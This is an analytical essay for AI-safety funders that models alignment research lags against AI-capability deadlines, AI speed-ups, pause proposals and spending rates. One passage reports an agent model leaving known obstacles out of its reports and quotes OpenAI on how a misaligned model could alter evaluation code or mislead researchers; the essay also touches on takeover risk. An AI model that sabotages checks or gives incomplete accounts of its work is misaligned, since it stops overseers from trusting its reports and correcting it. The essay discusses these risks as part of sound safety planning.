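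OpenAI's figures come closest to measuring ordinary alignment work, since they cover all of the company's research. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight.

Success depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Alignment researchers often build environments for training and evaluating models, and agents succeeded at just 29% of tasks of that kind, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same report.

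The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. A speed-up of that size across all of the wide agenda would cut its median lag to about 14 years and, at ρ = 0.5, give it a 24% chance of arriving in time.

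That is probably too generous for a theoretical agenda. OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind its latest models and said AI had helped carry them out. A funder should expect a large speed-up for projects with a numerical score and published methods to build on, like those in Anthropic's experiments with AI researchers, and a much smaller one for a project that still lacks its central idea.

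### What AI labour may not shorten

Suppose AI can do 60% of the work in the wide agenda ten times faster, but cannot speed up the other 40%. The median lag falls from 24 years to 11, and the chance of arriving in time at ρ = 0.5 rises from 9% to 35%. If AI did its 60% instantly, the lag would still be almost 10 years and the chance would be 41%. Past a certain point, extra AI labour adds little, and the funder's estimate depends mainly on the 40% that AI cannot speed up.

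The part of the lag that AI cannot speed up matters even more if AI progress also brings the deadline closer. If AI progress halved both the median deadline and the median lag, the wide agenda's chance of arriving in time would stay at 17%. But if it halved the time to the deadline and only 60% of the lag, leaving the other 40% unchanged, the median deadline would be 4 years, the median lag would be about 17 years, and the chance would fall to 11%.

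Researchers cannot test a method on a more capable model until someone has trained that model. Learning from human preferences had to wait about three years for a language model worth using it on, and more researchers would not have shortened the wait. Faster AI progress would shorten such waits, but it would also bring the deadline nearer. Suppose the first suitable test model arrives 80% of the way to the deadline. Researchers then have about 19 months to use it if the deadline is in year 8, and less than 10 months if it is in year 4.

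Checking whether a result can be trusted is hard even in mathematics, where software can verify a proof line by line. The website Left to Solve invited people to run their AI agents on open problems over Thanksgiving weekend, and reported more than 2,600 solutions within days. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some of the proofs were valid but answered a question that someone had translated wrongly for the software. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had already withdrawn 3 of its October proofs and that 14 others had needed repairs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will need years to work out exactly what the results establish.

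Most alignment research has no such software. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

In a passage that Zvi quotes, OpenAI describes how a misaligned model could alter evaluation code or mislead researchers about experiments. If reviewers missed the damage, it could weaken the safety measures for later models. Reviewers who take this risk seriously have to check AI work more slowly than a colleague's, so checking uses up part of the time saved in doing the research.

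AI can speed up adoption by writing the code that puts a method into a developer's training system. It cannot easily shorten a large training run that has already begun, or settle an argument inside a company about whether to delay a release. Some of these delays may shrink as AI takes over more of the work, but assuming they will fall to zero would need justification.

### The last years before the deadline

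The halved lag in the earlier table assumes that AI helps from the start. For difficult theoretical work, most of the help may come only once AI can do research as well as a good scientist, and by then the deadline may be close.

Call the length of this final period F, and suppose that AI makes research k times faster during it. By the deadline, researchers will have done T − F years of work at the ordinary pace, and the equivalent of k × F years in the final period. The research is therefore in time if:

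L < T + (k − 1) × F

For example, if the deadline is in year 8 and research goes ten times faster in the last year, researchers get through 17 years' worth of work. (If the deadline comes so soon that the whole wait falls within the final period, they get through k × T.) Averaging over the wide agenda's lags and the usual deadline, with the two independent, gives:

| Length of the final period | Research 3 times faster | Research 10 times faster |
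|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 17% |
| 3 months | 18% | 22% |
| 6 months | 19% | 27% |
| 1 year | 22% | 38% |
| 2 years | 26% | 56% |
| 3 years | 31% | 67% |

If AI speeds up research tenfold, each month added to the final period, up to a length of one year, raises the estimate by almost two percentage points, about as much as delaying the deadline by nine months. Three months at ten times the normal pace have about the same effect as a year at three times the normal pace, because both add roughly two years of work. Two funders could agree on the agenda, the median deadline and how much AI speeds up research, and still estimate 22% and 67% because one expects a final period of three months and the other expects three years.

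The table is too optimistic if AI cannot speed up the last steps. Suppose checking and adopting a result takes a year, however fast the research goes. The research must then be complete a year before the deadline, and any faster research after that point comes too late. A one-year final period would add nothing, so the chance would be 17% instead of 38%. A two-year final period would give 38% instead of 56%.

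The length of the final period probably also depends on when the deadline falls. Forethought argues that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, there will be little time to use AI researchers while people still control them. If it happens in 2045, progress afterwards will probably be slower, and people might be able to use a great deal of AI labour. One reason is that if each improvement in AI is hard to make, full automation comes later and progress is slower afterwards.

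Suppose the final period always lasts an eighth of the time to the deadline, with a tenfold speed-up and no fixed year for checking. That period is still one year long when the deadline is in year 8.

| Deadline | Chance with a final period of 1 year | Chance with a final period of an eighth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 24% | 11% |
| Year 8 | 34% | 34% |
| Year 16 | 52% | 66% |

Averaged over all deadlines, both versions give about 38%. But in the version where the final period shrinks with the deadline, AI researchers help a slow agenda much less when the deadline is early, which is when it most needs their help. A funder who is nearly sure that the deadline is within five years should therefore not use the 38% figure.

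People can do some of the checking and adoption work before the final period begins. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that if AI help is close, a way to verify an approach is one of the most important things to produce now, because it would let researchers hand the approach off. With a two-year final period, a tenfold speed-up and a year of checking and adoption, the wide agenda has a 38% chance of arriving in time. Cutting that year to six months would raise the chance to about 47%, even with no further speed-up in the research.

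## Comparing agendas and deciding what to fund

The expected value of an agenda is the product of three numbers:

value = P × C × B

P is the arrival chance, C is the completion share, and B is the benefit if the result is in use before the deadline. A funder could measure B as the percentage-point reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe, allowing for the chance that developers adopt the method and it does not work.

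The quick agenda has a median lag of 3 years (σ = 0.3), and the wide agenda has a median lag of 24 years (σ = 0.85). Suppose 40% of the quick agenda's projects eventually reach use, but only 10% of the wide agenda's do. With a median deadline of 8 years, the quick agenda has an 87% × 40% = 35% chance of being in use in time, and the wide agenda has a 17% × 10% = 1.7% chance. The wide agenda is therefore the better choice only if its benefit would be at least about 20 times as large.

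| Median time to the deadline | Quick agenda, P × C | Wide agenda, P × C | Benefit ratio at which the wide agenda wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 25% | 0.6% | 40 |
| 8 years | 35% | 1.7% | 20 |
| 24 years | 40% | 5% | 8 |

Ratios this large are hard to reach, because no agenda can remove more risk than there is. If the total risk is 20% and the quick agenda would remove 2 points, the wide agenda could remove at most all 20, which is ten times as much. That ratio is enough to favour the wide agenda if the median deadline is 24 years, but not if it is 8 or 4. To prefer the wide agenda with a four-year median, a funder must believe that the quick one would remove less than a fortieth of the risk. Someone who shares Soares's view that alignment needs new concepts might well believe this, but it is a strong claim about the quick agenda and needs its own defence.

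Residual value helps the wide agenda a lot when the deadline is near. If late results in both agendas keep a tenth of their value, the ratio falls from 40 to 17 with the four-year median and from 20 to 14 with the eight-year median.

A funder who gives equal weight to all three medians should average the arrival chances first and then divide, which gives a ratio of about 14. Averaging the three ratios in the table would give 23 and make the wide agenda look worse than it is.

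### What the next grant changes

These figures describe whole agendas, but a funder usually decides whether to make one more grant. With the eight-year median, a grant that cut a year from the lag of every project in the wide agenda would raise the arrival chance from 17% to 19%, which would increase the agenda's value by about 12%. A grant that raised the completion share from 10% to 12% would increase it by 20%. In the quick agenda, cutting a year from every lag would raise the arrival chance from 87% to 94%, which is worth as much as raising the completion share from 40% to 43%.

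A grant's impact includes only what would not have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for the same project a few months later, the grant's impact is limited to starting the project those few months sooner.

### Why a portfolio differs from a ranking

The best projects in an agenda usually get funded first, so each further dollar achieves less, and giving all the money to the top-ranked agenda may not be the best choice. In their model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guess that doubling a year's research spending raises that year's progress by only about 23%.

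Suppose each agenda's value grows with spending in the same way, and the wide agenda's benefit is ten times the quick agenda's.

| Median time to the deadline | Agenda at the top of the ranking | Wide agenda's share of the money in the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | Quick | 12% |
| 8 years | Quick | 27% |
| 24 years | Wide | 58% |

With the eight-year median, the best split delivers about 24% more value than giving everything to the quick agenda. The wide agenda's exact share is uncertain, because Cook and Corlouer's range for the effect of doubling is roughly 1.07 to 1.5, which would put the share between 31% and 15%.

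The other reason to spread the money is that slow projects tend to fail together. Suppose ten projects have the wide agenda's lags, all of them will eventually produce a working method, and one method is enough. Each has a 17% chance of arriving in time. The chance that at least one does would be 85% if each faced a separate deadline, but it is 58% because they all face the same one. It would be 16% if that deadline fell in year 4 and 98% if it fell in year 16. An eleventh slow project would succeed mostly when the deadline is late and one of the other ten has probably succeeded already, whereas a quick project could also succeed when the deadline is early.

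This effect is small for speculative research. If each of the ten projects' ideas has only a one-in-ten chance of being workable at all, the two figures are 16% and 15%, because most of the projects that fail would have failed even without a deadline. If the benefits of several successes add up, a shared deadline makes very good and very bad outcomes more likely without reducing the expected total.

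### What a year's delay is worth

A funder can also try to delay the deadline. Research arrives in time if its lag, L, is shorter than the time left, T, so delaying the deadline by a year (L < T + 1) has the same effect as cutting a year from the lag (L − 1 < T). For a project in the wide agenda, either change is worth about 2 percentage points.

Delaying the deadline helps every project in the field, including those the funder has never heard of, while speeding up one project helps only that project. If the field has 100 projects, delaying the deadline by a year does as much good as making all 100 finish a year sooner.

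A recent decision by Anthropic shows how hard a delay of that size is to get. In November 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that no incident prompted the delay and that it was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, and that the company will extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January.

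According to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's model implies that six weeks without a large training run at the company postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a new frontier model, during which it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous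 model, which is only slightly worse.

The next table converts these estimates into chances of arriving before the deadline. It uses the log-normal distribution for the deadline, with a median of 8 years, and assumes that the deadline moves by the same number of days.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Gain for the quick agenda | Gain for the wide agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic | 2–3 days | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |
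| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |
| One-year delay | 1 year | 6.5 points | 2.0 points |

The quick agenda gains more in every row because more of its projects finish close to the most likely deadline. With a median deadline of 4 years, a one-year delay would add 15 points for the quick agenda and about 1.5 for the wide one. Campaigning for a delay would therefore mainly help research that is nearly ready.

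Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can set Anthropic back that much even if it postpones the deadline by only a few days. Counting only those days also omits what the company does with the six weeks. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Any alignment project that finishes more than three days sooner because of those people gains more from the transfer than from the delay.

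Outsiders cannot easily confirm how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

### Longer delays

In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposed waiting periods would not add that much time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years rather than two, and that the United States would probably need an agreement with China to get them.

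Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If that worked and no deadline could fall before then, the quick agenda would almost certainly arrive in time, but the wide agenda's chance would rise only from 17% to about 29%. Most of the slow projects would still be late, so funders would still have to choose between agendas.

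A delay by one company moves the deadline only if that company would have reached it first. The same is true of countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines what would happen if American developers slowed down and Chinese developers did not have to. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held back their releases, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might slow down too. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, a national slowdown would move the deadline by more than a simple comparison of the two countries' speeds suggests.

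Slowing AI progress could also postpone new cures and other large benefits, as Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, and the arrival chance does not include this loss. They favour preparing now to be able to slow down, and deciding later whether the risks justify it. A funder comparing a delay with a research grant should subtract the lost benefits from the value of the delay, since making alignment research faster does not postpone them.

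### Which timelines to plan for

Cotton-Barratt argued for giving extra weight to early deadlines because fewer people will have worked on safety by then. Others add that the risk of an AI takeover is higher if AI arrives soon, so there is more risk to remove.

Forethought accepts both points but thinks they leave out too much. If AI arrives later, money and staff have more time to grow, and researchers have more time to understand the problem. The benefit of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two Forethought researchers each estimated that value for three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One estimated that a future without a takeover would be worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and the other put the difference at 54%. Both thought an early date made it more likely that a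 handful of people would end up with nearly all the power. They valued the 2045 scenario less than the 2035 one, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

On these figures, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. They would also have to weight each scenario by its probability. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this threshold. It advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully when there is no time to train people or start organisations.

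The 29% and 54% figures are weak evidence. The two researchers say they could easily have reached the opposite conclusion with a slightly different model, or by making the estimates on another day. Their advice to funders depends less on those figures than on the difficulty of spending money quickly, and the lag calculations support that advice. If the deadline were the end of 2027, even the quick agenda would have well under a 1% chance of arriving in time. Planning for that date means funding work that is almost finished, and only a limited amount of such work exists.

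John Wentworth, by contrast, argues in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022) that timelines hardly matter when choosing what to research. He estimates that developers could build, test and deploy the best existing alignment idea in about 18 months at most. If AI will take off later than that, he thinks researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether they have 10 years or 100. For recruiting and training people, he puts the threshold at about five years.

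In a comment, Daniel Paleka objected that timelines are closely tied to whether the first dangerous systems will resemble today's. Interpretability tools made for current models might fail completely on a different design. Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but said researchers should then study that question directly.

Another commenter said that some work, such as defining what an agent is, has a large benefit but only after many years. Wentworth replied that the most valuable foundational work solves problems that many approaches share, so it produces useful results along the way. His argument depends on this claim. If slow research produces useful results steadily, it loses little when the deadline comes early, and a funder can mostly ignore the date. If the results come only at the end, the wide agenda needs a benefit ratio of 20 when the median deadline is 8 years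 away but only 8 when it is 24 years away, a difference easily large enough to change a decision. A funder can find out which kind of agenda they have by asking which results from its first five years anyone has used.

Wentworth's own rule also leads to a different conclusion now. In 2022 few forecasters expected AI to take off within 18 months, but by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI would beat top experts before 2028. For anyone who accepts that forecast, timelines now matter under Wentworth's rule.

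Zvi warns against relying on any one date. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs the crucial events to come after 2027, or if it assumes they will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. This is a reason for funders making several grants to support both quick and slow research, even if the split is very uneven.

### How fast to spend the money

Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate the best use of a safety budget over time. In their model, a single funder decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers, and how much to invest for later. Research and influence together make the world better prepared. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so the first efforts achieve little, later ones much more, and the last ones little again. Cook and Corlouer average this chance over a log-normal distribution of AGI dates and search for the spending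 plan that maximizes the average.

Their main result was that funders collectively should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending was no more than 3%. The 35% rate assumed a median AGI date of 2030 and a hard alignment problem. With a median of 2040 and medium difficulty, the best rate was about 12%.

A harder problem meant spending faster when the median was 2030, but more slowly when it was 2040 or 2050. The S-shape probably explains this. If the problem is hard and there is time, a funder does better to invest until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer also found that a funder who expects AGI soon should only occasionally save money in case it comes late.

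The model is more useful for deciding how fast to spend than for choosing between agendas. Like the earlier donation model, it has no research lag, so it can't be used to compare a 3-year agenda with a 24-year one. It also assumes that the funder cannot change the date of AGI. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness, especially for anyone who expects AGI late, is that it doesn't properly account for other people's research.

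The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about some of his estimates for only five minutes. The estimate of starting money was soon wrong. It included roughly $32 billion available to the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, but Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that, and his company FTX went bankrupt the month after the model was published. Halving the starting money in the model reduces the chance of success by about 31%.

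### A reviewer's checklist

Someone reviewing a funding proposal can find the most common errors without redoing the calculation.

| Error | How it shows in a proposal |
|---|---|
| Comparing medians | It dismisses or approves an agenda because the typical lag is longer or shorter than the typical time to the deadline, and gives no spread for either. |
| Mixing end points | It compares lags that start or stop at different events, such as a first paper and a working prototype, or uses a deadline that does not match the result. |
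| Counting completion twice | It multiplies an overall chance of success by an arrival chance, although the first figure already covers being in time. |
| Treating the deadline as a fixed date | A slip of a few months turns a project with full value into one with none. |
| False precision | It ranks agendas by small differences and does not show what happens to the ranking when the inputs change. |

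Funders can easily count completion twice by accident, because experts often give a single probability that already includes it, as Christiano did with his 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals. Multiplying that 10% by the wide agenda's 17% would give 1.7% and undervalue ARC's work almost sixfold. The 10% should replace P × C. ARC's agenda would then need about 3.5 times the benefit of the quick agenda to be worth as much, rather than the 20 times that double counting implies.

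To check for false precision, a reviewer can recalculate the ranking with median deadlines of 4 and 24 years and with the completion shares halved and doubled. If the same agenda ranks first every time, the exact inputs do not matter much. If the top agenda changes, the deciding input should be named in the proposal. In the example with a tenfold benefit, the quick agenda ranks first at 4 and 8 years and the wide agenda at 24, so a funder would learn more from a better estimate of the deadline than from a more precise value for either agenda.
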